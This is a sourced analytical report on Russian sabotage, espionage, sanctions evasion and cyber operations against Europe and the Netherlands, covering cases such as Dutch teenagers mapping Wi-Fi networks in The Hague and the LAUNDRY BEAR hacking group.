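| Institute for the Study of War | Suspicious drones, airspace violations, GPS jamming, cyberattacks, undersea sabotage and espionage believed to involve Russia | More than 120 in about a year |
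| German security agencies | Suspected sabotage attempts, including repeated drone sightings | 320 in 2025 |
| IISS, November 2026 | Sabotage incidents linked to Russian intelligence | Up 16% in the year to September 2026 |

Counts of Russian sabotage in Germany depend heavily on the standard of proof. German agencies recorded 320 suspected attempts in 2025, while the ICCT confidently attributes 15 operations in Germany to Russia over four years. The agencies' count must include false alarms. The ICCT must also have missed real operations, and it says the true number is probably higher, especially for recent months, because it waits for investigations to finish or for enough evidence to emerge.

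Even a strict count of Russian sabotage can include disputed cases. The IISS started with its own monitoring and data from Leiden University and ACLED, a project that tracks armed conflict. It rated the credibility of each case and dropped several fires in Lithuania, Latvia, Wales and Germany for lack of direct evidence. But it still listed Baltic seabed cables among Russia's targets, and CSIS lists anchors among Russia's weapons. The AIVD and MIVD have not established that any of the recent cable breaks they discuss was sabotage.

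The widely repeated figure of more than 110 acts and attempts between January and July is probably wrong. ICCT's *In the Media* (2025) cites it from a Politico article, which based it on a report by the ICCT and the think tank GLOBSEC. If the figure covered only January to July 2025, those seven months would account for almost three quarters of the 151 operations that the ICCT attributed to Russia over four years, and they would fall in the half-year in which the IISS saw a dip. More likely, 110 was the running total up to July 2025. The ICCT then added about 40 operations in the following seven months, which would fit the rise that the Dutch services saw, although some of these may be older cases that it could only attribute later.

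### Fewer incidents, but more fires and bombs

The November 2026 IISS report covers the period since the MIVD's last observations. It found 14 arson attacks in the year to September 2026, up from seven the year before, and 11 incidents with explosive devices, up from four.

The percentages in The Insider imply about 100 recorded incidents in the earlier year, when seven arson attacks made up 7% of the total, and about 90 in the later year, when 14 made up 16%. The IISS therefore seems to have recorded slightly fewer hostile acts overall but more sabotage, and more violent sabotage. This is consistent with its statement that Russian intelligence activity as a whole declined.

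The IISS identifies three waves of hybrid activity since late 2024:

- 55 incidents from November 2024 to March 2025, about half of them in Germany
- 61 incidents from September to December 2025, more than a third of them in Poland
- 25 incidents in August and September 2026, mostly in Poland, Germany and the Baltic states

The first wave does not fit the MIVD's account, in which sabotage was declining by then. This may be because the MIVD's trend covers only sabotage that it can attribute to the Russian services. The two accounts agree better from the second half of 2025. In November that year an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, part of a key supply route to Ukraine. The Polish authorities blamed Russian intelligence and detained several people, but two Ukrainian suspects fled to Belarus, according to Sky News' *How Russia is using 'disposable agents' from Ukraine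 to sabotage Europe* (2026). If the tentative rise that the MIVD saw was in preparations, some of them evidently led to attacks.

The targets fit the MIVD's view that Russia mostly attacks military and logistical organisations. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the military industry accounted for 28% of incidents, transport for 22% and energy for 7%. On 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives was found at Leipzig airport near an Antonov cargo aircraft used for military deliveries to Ukraine, according to Fakti.bg's *Russian sabotage in Europe up 16% in a year*. That autumn, arsonists attacked ground stations for Starlink satellite internet in several countries, and Poland, Germany, Lithuania and Bulgaria planned a joint investigation. Russia denies running any campaign of sabotage, cyberattacks or drone flights in Europe.

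The IISS says Russia's sabotage campaign has failed strategically. Military aid to Ukraine continues, and European defence spending rose by 12.6% in 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*. Redlowska argues that even failed attacks serve Russia by spreading fear, tying up police and security services, and testing how European governments respond. Both can be true, depending on what Russia wants from the campaign. If Redlowska is right, the Kremlin has a reason to continue even though aid to Ukraine has not stopped, because each attack takes so few resources.

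The IISS thinks arrests remove intermediaries but are unlikely to deter the services that direct them. It also says an attack with many victims is possible. Using amateurs adds to that danger, because a coordinator in another country has little control over what an untrained recruit does with a bomb.

### No physical incidents in the Netherlands

The MIVD recorded no physical sabotage in the Netherlands in 2025, but it and the AIVD have detected several Russian cyber operations and preparations for sabotage there. The test parcels show that Russia has also used people in the Netherlands for an operation aimed elsewhere. Police made arrests after a minor mapped the digital networks of embassies in The Hague for a pro-Russian hacker group.

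Russian saboteurs could use the Netherlands without targeting it. Its busy ports, good roads and fast parcel services make it a convenient place to test a delivery route. Dutch police looking only for attacks on Dutch targets would miss such tests, especially when the person posting the parcel doesn't know what it is for.

### Drones that nobody could trace

The Dutch authorities received a growing number of drone reports in October and November 2025. The defence minister told parliament in June, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, that reports had not continued at that level into 2026. She said such incidents fit Russia's hybrid threat but are hard to trace to anyone, partly because investigators rarely recover a drone.

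The drop in reports does not show whether Russia was responsible. Russia may have flown some of the drones and then stopped. Alternatively, news coverage may have led people to report aircraft and hobby drones they would otherwise have ignored, and they may have lost interest when the coverage faded. The sightings fit a known pattern, which is a reason to investigate Russia but weak evidence that it was responsible, because almost any unexplained drone near an airport would fit.

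Reports of drones taking off from cargo ships in Dutch waters have also risen sharply. In May 2025 inspectors searched the *HAV Dolphin* after reports that drones had been launched from it over the North Sea and the Baltic, but they found no evidence. The ship had an all-Russian crew and sailed under the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. Witnesses also saw seven drones around the Russian cargo ship *Lauga* near the German island of Borkum, close to the Dutch border, and a search of that ship found nothing. These searches prove little, since a crew could throw a drone overboard before inspectors arrive.

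French authorities seized the tanker *Boracay* in late September 2025. They suspected it had helped launch drones over Denmark a few days earlier, according to *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026). The explosive drone found in Leipzig a year later gave investigators a device to examine, which the Dutch sightings had not.

### Seabed cables and the shadow fleet

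The *Boracay* belongs to Russia's shadow fleet. According to the MIVD, Russia uses this fleet, mostly ageing oil tankers with false insurance papers or flag registrations, to get around Western sanctions. The minister said the fleet has grown enormously and become increasingly important to the Russian war effort. Her government was working on a national strategy against it and planned to send parliament a bill after the summer of 2026.

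The fleet's role in selling oil is well established, but its role in sabotage is not. The AIVD and MIVD discuss four recent cases of cable damage in the Baltic region, and none is a proven attack:

- In November 2024 the Chinese-flagged *Yi Peng 3*, which had left a Russian port, very probably damaged two cables by dragging its anchor. Investigators have not established sabotage.
- The *Eagle S*, a shadow fleet ship, very probably disrupted Estlink 2, a power cable in the Gulf of Finland. Investigators have not established sabotage here either.
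- In January 2025 the anchor of the *Vezhen* damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia. Sweden seized the ship and concluded that it was not sabotage.
- On 31 December 2025 Finland boarded the *Fitburg*, on its way from St Petersburg to Israel, after damage to a telecoms cable. It let the ship continue on 12 January 2026 while the investigation went on.

Anchors sometimes drag by accident, and a captain acting on Russian orders would want deliberate damage to look accidental. Even a thorough investigation may not reveal what the crew intended. So far the damage has had limited effects, because other telecoms cables can usually carry the traffic and repairs are quick.

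The AIVD and MIVD know of no sabotage to seabed cables in the Netherlands, but they have established that Russia maps infrastructure in the North Sea, the Baltic and the Atlantic, and that some of its activities there point to espionage. Russia could later use this knowledge for sabotage. The minister expects the amount of infrastructure in the North Sea to keep growing over the coming decades, which will give spies and saboteurs more targets. Losing several cables at once would be much more serious than losing one, because the remaining cables might not be able to carry all the traffic.

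### GPS jamming and satellites that come too close

GPS interference happens every day, according to the minister. It affects airlines as well as armed forces. The MIVD covers it in a passage about space, outside its chapter on Russia, and does not say who is responsible.

The MIVD also says satellites belonging to "countries of concern" (in translation) increasingly manoeuvre close to other satellites. From there they could gather intelligence or sabotage the other satellites. Experts fear that Russia or China could launch satellites supposedly to clear space debris or do research, and later use them to disable Western ones. A satellite built to remove debris also has to approach other objects, so the manoeuvre alone does not reveal its purpose, as with ships passing over seabed cables.

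The minister said the MIVD continuously investigates reports that Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Placing nuclear weapons in space is prohibited, and the MIVD works with private space companies partly to help check whether countries comply with the ban.

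## Human espionage and the purchase of foreign technology

Sabotage attracts more attention than spying because it is more visible, but the MIVD says espionage still plays "a leading role" (in translation) for the Russian services. They use human and technical sources to obtain strategic secrets, knowledge and technology that could give Russia a political or military advantage.

The MIVD doesn't explain this judgement or say how many cases it knows of, but some of the reasons are easy to guess. Planning a war against NATO requires detailed knowledge of its forces, and an arms industry under sanctions needs foreign parts and designs. Espionage can also remain useful for much longer than an act of sabotage such as arson, because an undetected source inside a ministry or a chip company can supply information for years.

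### Officers and their covers

Russian intelligence officers use "various covers" (in translation) to obtain this information, according to the MIVD, which does not list them. Diplomatic cover is the classic one. For example, the AIVD (2020) reported disrupting the work of an officer of the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, who was accredited as a diplomat at the Russian embassy in The Hague and specialised in science and technology. He approached people with access to sensitive information and paid some of them. All his sources worked, or had worked, in the Dutch high-tech sector. He and a second Russian intelligence officer had to leave the country.

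Former employees are attractive sources because they may remember a great deal about a production process, and their old employer's security staff no longer pay attention to them.

Members of parliament asked the defence minister whether foreign attempts to approach, influence or pressure defence staff are increasing. She declined to say in public, according to the Tweede Kamer record of June 2026. She said that staff can report unwanted approaches through a formal system, and that it is hard in practice to establish whether a state is behind one. A message on social media could come from a spy, a fraudster or a genuine recruiter. Even if the ministry published the number of reports, a rise might only mean that staff had become more alert.

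In 2025 the MIVD also found several defence employees who believed that a malicious elite was oppressing the people and who acted on that belief. Some also had pro-Russian sympathies. The service does not say that Russia recruited any of them, though Russian intelligence officers seeking sources in the armed forces would probably be interested in them.

### Online recruits in Ukraine and on NATO's eastern flank

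The Russian services are active in the countries along NATO's eastern border, where they collect information about the alliance's military capabilities. The MIVD warns that this can put Dutch troops serving there at risk of espionage. The services also operate in Ukraine, where they try to influence the war in Russia's favour. Since the expulsions of 2022, they have increasingly used agents recruited online to gather information.

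The MIVD doesn't describe what these agents do. El HuffPost's *Como un Pokémon Go, pero con sistemas de defensa antiaérea*, which summarises a 2026 *Financial Times* investigation, gives some idea by describing how Russia recruits minors through video games to photograph military targets in Ukraine. The title quotes a Western military officer, who compared the work to Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around looking for virtual creatures, except that the minors look for air defence systems.

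Recruiters find teenagers in online games and on chat platforms such as Discord, and usually pay them in cryptocurrency. The tasks start simple and gradually get harder, as in a game, so many of the teenagers don't fully realise what they are involved in. Russia first used this method to recruit Ukrainian teenagers for sabotage, then extended it to other European countries. Iran recruits in a similar way in Israel.

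In Ukraine, a photograph of an air defence launcher and its location could help Russia attack it the same day. A single photograph is much less useful in a NATO country at peace, but a steady supply could show which units arrive at a base, which roads they use and how well they guard their equipment. Agents who supply such photographs cannot easily find out what NATO commanders are planning, because that requires a source with access to the plans.

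### Three teenagers and a Wi-Fi sniffer

The annual report briefly describes the best-known Dutch case of online recruitment. The MIVD and AIVD found that a minor was mapping the digital networks of embassies and other organisations in The Hague at the request of a self-declared pro-Russian hacktivist group. Hacktivists present their cyberattacks as political activism, and some have state backing. The MIVD sent an official notice and the police made arrests. The MIVD says that timely intervention and cooperation between Dutch and foreign partners prevented something worse.

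Police arrested two 17-year-old boys on 22 September 2025, and the press reported the story four days later. One boy's father told the newspaper *De Telegraaf* that a pro-Russian hacker had recruited his son on Telegram, according to DutchNews.nl's *Two Dutch teens arrested for spying, possibly for Russia* (2025). In August the boy allegedly walked past Europol, Eurojust and the Canadian embassy with a Wi-Fi sniffer, a device that detects nearby wireless networks and intercepts data.

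Europol is the EU's police agency, and Eurojust helps prosecutors from different countries work together. Eurojust hosts the joint team investigating alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Netherlands detains 2 teens on suspicion of spying for pro-Russia hackers* (2025), so Russia has an obvious interest in what happens inside Eurojust.

Prosecutors said little at first. Their spokesperson, Brechtje van de Moosdijk, told reporters that the arrests were related to laws on state-sponsored interference, according to The Record. The prosecution service declined to confirm any pro-Russian link, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Dutch Authorities Arrest Teens in Foreign Interference Case*.

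On 17 October, after more press coverage, the service published a fuller account, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Teen Tied to Russian Hackers in Dutch Cyber Espionage Probe* summarises. One of the three suspects, all aged 17, was in contact with a hacker group affiliated with the Russian government. He told the other two to map Wi-Fi networks in The Hague on several occasions, and he passed the results to the client for a fee. Police questioned the third suspect and seized his data devices, but did not arrest him because his role was limited.

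One of the two arrested boys was first held in a juvenile detention centre, and the other was confined to his home. A court reviewed their detention behind closed doors on 8 October. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Three Dutch teens suspected of aiding foreign state in spying case*, the court placed the first boy under house arrest until 27 October, after which he could stay at home under lighter conditions while the investigation continued. It ended the second boy's house arrest, also with conditions. In June 2026 one of the boys was awaiting trial and faced a possible prison sentence, El HuffPost reported. Eight police officers had come to his parents' home to arrest him.

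The prosecution could rely on a law that had taken effect only a few months earlier, on 15 May 2025. The Netherlands had long banned traditional espionage, but the new law also made it a crime to pass a foreign government sensitive information that is not a state secret, or to do other work for it that could seriously harm Dutch interests. This mattered because prosecutors would have had trouble presenting a list of an embassy's Wi-Fi networks as a state secret, when anyone standing outside with a phone can see some of their names. The maximum sentence is eight years, or twelve in the most serious cases, such as when someone dies. Courts normally give 17-year-olds much lower sentences under juvenile law.

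### Who the boys were working for

The MIVD, the prosecutors and the newspapers disagree on several points.

| Point | MIVD annual report | Prosecutors, October 2025 | Press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved | One minor | Three 17-year-olds | At first two 17-year-olds |
| Client | A self-declared pro-Russian hacktivist group | A hacker group affiliated with the Russian government | A pro-Russian hacker, or several |
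| Targets | Embassies and other organisations | Wi-Fi networks in The Hague | Europol, Eurojust and one or more embassies |
| Service behind the tip | MIVD | MIVD | At first the AIVD |
| Pressure on the boy | Not mentioned | No indication of it | The hackers had his address and used it to pressure him |

Most of these differences are minor. The MIVD may have mentioned only the boy it discovered, and a newspaper could easily have credited the wrong service because both investigated the case.

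The MIVD calls the client a group of "self-declared" hacktivists, which signals some doubt about that label, but it doesn't say that the group belongs to the Russian state. The prosecutors describe the group as "affiliated" with the Russian government, which could mean anything from taking orders to receiving occasional help. Neither the MIVD nor the prosecutors name the group. By March 2026, DutchNews.nl (2026) was reporting that the prosecution service had called the case a Russian-directed plot, which is stronger than the October wording. The public evidence supports the view that a group friendly to Russia paid for the information, but it doesn't show whether an intelligence officer ordered it.

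The number of other teenagers the group reached is also uncertain. DutchNews.nl's *Three teenagers investigated for suspected spying for Russia* (2025) reports that the father told *De Telegraaf* that "many others" from the boys' school or neighbourhood had been drawn into the same Telegram channels. Prosecutors replied that they had no indication that other people close to the three were involved. Both may be right, because teenagers could have joined a channel without carrying out a task.

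If the prosecutors are right, the client had already received and paid for some of the results before the arrests, so the MIVD's statement that the operation was stopped in time is only partly true. The police may still have prevented a later break-in.

### What a Wi-Fi map is worth

Russia has used its own officers for similar work in The Hague. In 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four GRU officers who had parked a car full of electronic equipment outside a hotel next to the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog. The equipment included a hidden antenna for intercepting the building's wireless traffic, according to DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018). The discovery blew the cover of four trained GRU officers and publicly embarrassed Moscow.

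The teenagers were much cheaper to use, and Russia lost almost nothing when they were arrested. Uren (2025), in *The Cyberespionage Gig Economy*, compares the two operations and thinks the Russian services are still experimenting with recruiting local people. He doubts that such recruits can replace skilled officers.

The tasks also differed: the GRU team had come to break into the OPCW's network from the car park, while the teenagers were asked to find out which networks existed and where. This information could save a skilled hacker time by showing which networks looked weak or reached the street, but someone would still have to do the hacking. Hired teenagers and trained officers may therefore work best together, with the teenagers taking the risk of walking past the building.

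### How Russia buys what sanctions forbid

The MIVD says Russia still produces weapons on a large scale despite sanctions and limited access to raw materials, parts and semi-finished products. It says Russia has also kept developing new weapons, such as one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode. These drones increasingly combine a simple design with clever engineering.

The Russian intelligence services play an important part in acquiring foreign technology and dual-use goods for Russia's defence industry. Dual-use goods are hard to control because most buyers want them for civilian purposes. A chip made for a household appliance may also work in a drone, and a machine that cuts car parts may also cut missile parts. The MIVD says that Russia kept trying to obtain strategic goods in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe in 2025, and that Dutch companies with advanced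 technical knowledge may attract the Russian services' attention.

Sanctions have shifted the trade to other routes. The MIVD names the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Kazakhstan and China as countries through which Russia and Iran reroute goods. Typically, a trading company in one of these countries orders a product from a European manufacturer, then resells it to a buyer in Russia. The manufacturer can legally sell to the trading company's country, and the export papers list that country as the destination. The manufacturer may not know who the final buyer is, or may choose not to ask. Kazakhstan is especially useful for this because it is in a customs union with Russia.

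Members of the SGP, a small conservative Christian party, asked the defence minister what the Netherlands was doing about the route through Turkey and whether the Turkish government acknowledged the problem. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, she confirmed that evasion through Turkey occurs. She said the MIVD studies the buyers and their methods in depth and passes its findings to partners who can warn companies or block a purchase. The Dutch services also work on this in several international coalitions. She did not answer the question about the Turkish government.

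In 2025 the MIVD and AIVD stopped a number of deliveries of equipment that "countries of concern" (in translation) could have used for technical research related to weapons of mass destruction. Their partners included customs authorities and other intelligence services. The MIVD doesn't say how many deliveries it stopped, what the equipment was or which countries had ordered it. Russia may have been one of them, since the MIVD gives priority to Russian and Iranian purchasing, but the report does not show that it was.

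According to the MIVD, Russia, Iran, China and North Korea are working together increasingly closely to acquire goods and knowledge for weapons of mass destruction. Stopping goods on their way to one country may therefore also affect another. All four still depend partly on Western goods and knowledge, which gives the Netherlands and its allies some power to slow these programmes, but they must recognise a suspicious order before the goods are shipped.

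### Three years in prison for sharing microchip files

A Dutch court case shows that valuable technology can reach Russia without passing through customs. The Rotterdam district court sentenced a person to three years in prison for providing technical assistance to someone in Russia, or for use in Russia, according to *Netherlands* (2025), an article by the international law firm Duane Morris. Between January 2023 and August 2024, the defendant used Google Drive and Telegram to share files on how to manufacture microchips. The court had published its judgment by July 2025.

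The court acquitted the defendant of a further charge of taking similar files to Russia on USB sticks. Carrying a USB stick leaves far fewer records than uploading a file, which leaves them with the service provider and on the devices at both ends, so it may be harder to prove what someone took across a border. The court still called sharing technology with Russia extremely serious.

The case shows that someone in the Netherlands could use two everyday apps to send chip-making knowledge to Russia for more than a year and a half. The SVR officer whom the AIVD exposed in 2020 needed an embassy post and a network of paid sources to target the same sector. The case doesn't prove the MIVD's claim about the role of the intelligence services in procurement, because it was a sanctions case and the court did not need to find that the recipient worked for Russian intelligence.

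Besides files, chip production takes specialised machines, very pure materials and experienced engineers, all of which sanctions make harder for Russia to get. But files can save engineers years of trial and error, and they can be copied endlessly. In a second sanctions judgment, published at about the same time, the court confiscated €1 million in unlawful profits. Evading sanctions is evidently profitable enough to attract people who have no interest in helping Russia.

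### Satellites from China

Russia also gets military help from countries that don't take part in Western sanctions. The MIVD describes Russia as a former space power that now has to buy satellite technology from its neighbour. Sanctions since 2014 have made it very difficult for Russia to obtain advanced Western components, and many of its highly trained engineers have moved abroad.

According to the MIVD, Russia has too few reconnaissance satellites of its own to keep up with the pace of modern warfare, and this affects the war in Ukraine every day. Reconnaissance satellites find important targets far behind the front, including command posts and supply centres, for long-range weapons to attack. A missile that can fly 500 kilometres is of limited use without target information that is still accurate when the missile arrives.

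Russia tries to fill the gap with drones, publicly available satellite images, and complete satellites and images bought from Chinese companies. The companies avoid publicity because they fear Western sanctions, but they want foreign customers, and Russia cannot buy products of this quality elsewhere. The MIVD calls the cooperation worrying and expects it to intensify in the coming years.

China's support for Russia goes beyond space technology. The MIVD calls China's position on the war "pseudo-neutral" (in translation) and says military cooperation between the two countries intensified strongly over the past year. Chinese exports to Russia are still growing, and the Russian arms industry can use some of these products. China also buys Russian oil and gas, which helps pay for the war. In 2025 the EU sanctioned several Chinese organisations, including two banks, for helping Russia evade EU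 restrictions.

In return, China's army, which has little combat experience, wants to learn from Russia's. In 2025 a group of hackers revealed a 2023 agreement under which Russia would supply China with several dozen vehicles for airborne troops and train soldiers to use them. The MIVD also cites media reports that China's foreign minister told the EU that his country could not accept a Russian defeat, because the United States would then turn its attention to China. If he said this, China has a reason to keep helping Russia even when the trade brings in little money.

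### Missiles from Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea supply weapons more directly. According to the MIVD, Iran again delivered short-range missiles to Russia for the war in 2025, though the service does not report that Russia has used them. It also reports that North Korea continued to supply short-range missiles that Russia fires at targets in Ukraine. The MIVD gives no numbers for either, so readers cannot tell how much they add to Russia's own production.

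Both suppliers also benefit from working with Russia. North Korea is using the cooperation to modernise its industry, including its arms industry. Iran signed a strategic partnership with Russia in January 2025, and the two countries expanded their cooperation in space. Five months later, a twelve-day war with Israel weakened Iran. The MIVD says the cooperation has since become more essential to Iran because it helps the country rebuild its forces.

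Iran may have fewer missiles to spare while it tries to replace its own losses, although it may still sell some if Russia provides something it needs more. For the Netherlands, the exchange means that technology sold to one of these countries could strengthen another.

### Chemical weapons in Ukraine

On 4 July 2025 the MIVD and AIVD announced, together with Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), that Russia was intensifying its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, despite the worldwide ban on them. In its annual report the MIVD says that this use continues and involves chloropicrin as well as tear gas. The Dutch services also assess that Russia is still investing in its chemical and biological programmes.

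Chloropicrin is a choking agent, which attacks the lungs. It works like tear gas but is stronger, and in high concentrations it can kill, especially in enclosed spaces such as trench shelters and cellars. Soldiers who run outside to breathe expose themselves to drones and artillery, so the gas can contribute to deaths even when the dose is not fatal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of both substances in war, though it allows police to use tear gas against riots. Chloropicrin is on the treaty's third list of controlled chemicals, which covers substances that also have large-scale civilian uses. The MIVD stresses that using a listed substance as a weapon is never allowed. Chloropicrin's civilian uses make it harder to cut off supplies, because a country can have legitimate reasons to make or buy it.

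The MIVD states Russia's use of chloropicrin as fact, without the hedging it uses elsewhere. The annual report gives no evidence that outsiders could examine, such as dates, places, numbers of attacks or laboratory results, and cites no OPCW findings. The German service's agreement makes the claim more credible, but less so if both countries relied on the same intelligence. Independent confirmation would require battlefield samples and a reliable record of who had handled them. A positive test would prove that chloropicrin was present, but investigators would still have to show which side had used it.

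## Cyber espionage against Dutch police and officials' chat accounts

Hackers who work from Russia can continue after diplomats are expelled. According to the MIVD, Russian cyber actors were very active against Europe in 2025, as in earlier years. A cyber actor is a group carrying out cyber operations that investigators track as one unit, often without knowing who its members are. These actors try to break into government systems in the Netherlands and other EU and NATO countries, partly to learn about support for Ukraine.

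The annual report describes how hackers copied the work contact details of Dutch police staff in 2024, and how a Russian cyber actor later got into the chat accounts of several Dutch government employees. In both cases the hackers used the systems much as a legitimate user would, without having to break encryption.

### Hackers inside and outside the Russian services

The MIVD describes two kinds of Russian cyber actor. Some have direct ties to the Russian intelligence and security services, while others are pro-Russian attackers who are further removed from the government but still have its support. Moscow has less control over the second kind, who may choose some of their own targets, and it can more easily deny responsibility for their attacks. The group that paid teenagers to map Wi-Fi networks in The Hague seems to be of the second kind.

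The MIVD also says the number of different Russian actors is growing, but gives no figures. Russia may be setting up more groups, or investigators may be getting better at telling existing ones apart. The groups are hard to count because security companies each track hackers in their own way. According to *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra* (2026), from the FBI's internet crime reporting centre, IC3, the group that the Dutch services call LAUNDRY BEAR has at least three other names, which may not all cover exactly the same activity. The document is a joint advisory by agencies from 16 countries, including both Dutch services.

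The actors' methods range from relatively simple spearphishing to advanced malware (malicious software). Spearphishing uses deceptive messages, sent by email, phone or another channel, to get information from one person or a small group, or to make them install malware. A group that uses simple methods may be capable of more advanced ones. Advanced malware is expensive to develop, and defenders can learn to recognise it once they find it, so hackers have reason to try spearphishing first.

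### A stolen cookie and the police address list

In September 2024 hackers got into the account of one Dutch police employee. The AIVD and MIVD traced the attack to a Russian group that nobody had publicly identified before, named it LAUNDRY BEAR, and published their findings on 27 May 2025.

The hackers got in with a stolen browser cookie, according to The Record's *Dutch intelligence unmasks previously unknown Russian hacking group 'Laundry Bear'*. A website stores this small file in the browser when someone logs in, so that they don't have to enter the password again on every page. Anyone who copies the cookie to another computer can appear to the website as the logged-in user, without needing the password or, usually, the extra code that many sites ask for at login.

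The Dutch services think an infostealer, malware that searches a computer for passwords and cookies, may have taken the cookie from the employee's browser, and that LAUNDRY BEAR then bought it on a criminal forum. The thieves may not have known that their customer worked for Russia, just as many low-level agents in Russian sabotage don't seem to know whom they work for.

After gaining access, the group copied contact details from the police address list, according to Security Affairs' *Russia linked APT Laundry Bear linked to 2024 Dutch police attack*. It needed only one account, presumably because any employee could look up colleagues. *Learn from Laundry Bear* (2025), published by the Dutch government's Digital Government, says the hackers obtained the work contact details of all officers. Polskie Radio put the number at about 63,000.

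The services could not establish whether the hackers took anything else from the police, according to the AIVD's *Unknown Russian group behind hacks Dutch targets* (2025). The services found that the group had also hacked several other Dutch organisations. They informed these organisations and helped them take protective measures.

Work contact details are much less sensitive than criminal files, but they help hackers choose targets and write convincing false messages. LAUNDRY BEAR appears to value them, since it again copied organisations' address lists in a campaign against email servers that began in 2025. According to the joint advisory, data stolen earlier was a likely source of new targets' addresses.

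### Why the group attacked the police

The MIVD says LAUNDRY BEAR often attacks organisations that matter to Russia's war in Ukraine, such as NATO countries' defence ministries, parts of their armed forces and defence suppliers. The group is also interested in companies that provide IT and digital services, according to The Stack's *New Russian threat actor seen plundering NATO member email accounts*. Police forces have little to do with the war, and the MIVD writes that the group seems to have attacked the Dutch police opportunistically.

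This fits the way the hackers got in, because a group that buys stolen cookies depends on what criminals have for sale. If they offer a cookie for a police account, it is worth trying even if the group had not planned to attack the police.

The press gave a different explanation for the police hack in 2025. NL Times' *Spy agencies* quoted Reesink as saying that the hackers "were looking for data on military deliveries to Ukraine", and presented this as the purpose of the hack. A police address list contains almost nothing about arms deliveries, so Reesink was probably describing what the group wants in general. In their joint statement, which Polskie Radio quoted, the two services said that the group sought information on Western arms deliveries to Ukraine and on the military equipment that Western governments buy and produce.

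Microsoft's findings make pure chance a less likely explanation. The company says the group regularly targets law enforcement agencies in NATO countries, especially countries that give Ukraine direct military or humanitarian support. The group may therefore have been interested in police forces generally, and attacked the Dutch police when a cookie became available.

### What Microsoft saw

Microsoft calls the group Void Blizzard in *New Russia-affiliated actor Void Blizzard targets critical sectors for espionage*, published alongside the Dutch findings. Microsoft has high confidence that the group is affiliated with Russia and says the group has been active since at least April 2024, five months before the police hack. Microsoft's account is not fully independent of the Dutch one, because the company worked on the investigation with the AIVD, the MIVD and the FBI. But Microsoft also has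 its own evidence, because the group stole much of its material from Microsoft's cloud services.

According to the company, once the group got in, it probably used automated tools to copy email and files in bulk. These included any mailboxes and folders that colleagues had shared with the victim, so one stolen login could expose several people's data. In a few cases the group also read conversations in the chat and meeting software Microsoft Teams, and in some organisations it mapped users, devices and access rights.

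LAUNDRY BEAR initially relied on stolen login details and password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts). The AIVD and MIVD say it still had a high success rate compared with some other Russian groups. They attribute this to its speed and efficient use of automation, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft, Dutch security agencies lift veil on Laundry Bear cyber espionage group*. They also say its simple methods helped it go unnoticed, probably because a login with a valid password or cookie looks normal.

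Other Russian state hackers had attacked many of the same organisations. For example, in October 2024 the group got into several accounts at a Ukrainian aviation organisation that GRU hackers had targeted in 2022. Microsoft takes this as a sign that the groups' parent organisations want similar information. It could also mean that the Russian services don't share everything they steal, so several of them go after the same email.

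In April 2025 LAUNDRY BEAR began stealing passwords directly, so it no longer had to depend on what criminals were selling. It sent more than 20 non-governmental organisations in Europe and the United States a fake invitation to a European defence summit. The invitation contained a QR code that led to an imitation of Microsoft's login page, where the group could capture the victim's password and cookie.

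### How the group continued after its exposure

The MIVD says that LAUNDRY BEAR continued operating after the Dutch services exposed it. According to the joint advisory, by about July 2025 it was using a much more technical method to attack organisations that use Zimbra, an email software package. Its earlier false messages required victims to follow a link and enter a password, but the new attack only required Zimbra users to view an email in their browser. Hidden code in the email then tried to copy the last 90 days of their email, the organisation's address list, and passwords and login codes that would let the hackers regain access.

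The code exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has released a fix. The fix came in November 2025, about four months after the attacks began, but the method still worked in July 2026 against organisations that had not installed the update. Since at least November 2025, the group has also sent its emails from accounts it had already taken over, so they come from genuine addresses. Staff who have learned to distrust unknown senders are less likely to suspect these emails, and with this method it is too late to spot the attack after opening one.

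The group attacked many Ukrainian users before it turned to the United States and other NATO countries. According to the agencies, Russian hackers increasingly use Ukraine as a testing ground as well as a priority target. If they are right, other countries could get an early warning by studying attacks there.

Laundry Bear's attacks on Zimbra mail servers hit many Western defence companies, subcontractors and IT service providers, but no Dutch organisations, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian hacker group known as Laundry Bear hacks Zimbra mail servers* (2026). The services had warned Dutch organisations about the group a year earlier, which may have helped, though the hackers may also have found few suitable Zimbra users in the Netherlands.

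The agencies give a mixed assessment of the group's skill. They consider the Zimbra attack evidence of increasingly sophisticated capabilities. But the software it used to collect the stolen data was simple and showed signs of AI-assisted coding, and they conclude that the group probably lacks advanced technical knowledge, especially in software development. Both may be true, since a group can obtain one excellent method through luck, a purchase or help from a more capable service without being good at software development.

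It is unclear whether the exposure made LAUNDRY BEAR change its methods, because the group had already started changing them in April 2025, a month before the Dutch announcement. The agencies think the group may abandon the current Zimbra campaign as more organisations install the fix, but will very likely keep attacking Western email systems.

### Fake support staff on Signal and WhatsApp

The campaign against chat accounts targets people rather than organisations. On 9 March 2026, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Heerma (2026) told parliament in *Russische Federatie verantwoordelijk voor grootschalige compromittatie accounts chatapps* that Russian state actors were breaking into the Signal and WhatsApp accounts of dignitaries, military personnel and civil servants worldwide. The AIVD and MIVD published an advisory the same day.

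The attackers trick users rather than exploit technical flaws in the apps, most often by posing as a Signal support chatbot. A message warns the victim of suspicious activity on the account and asks them to complete a verification process, according to CyberInsider's *Signal and WhatsApp accounts of govt officials targeted by Russian hackers*. The attackers then try to register the victim's phone number on their own device, and the app texts the victim a verification code, as it would for anyone changing phones. If the victim passes on this code, and in some cases a PIN, the attackers can take over the account.

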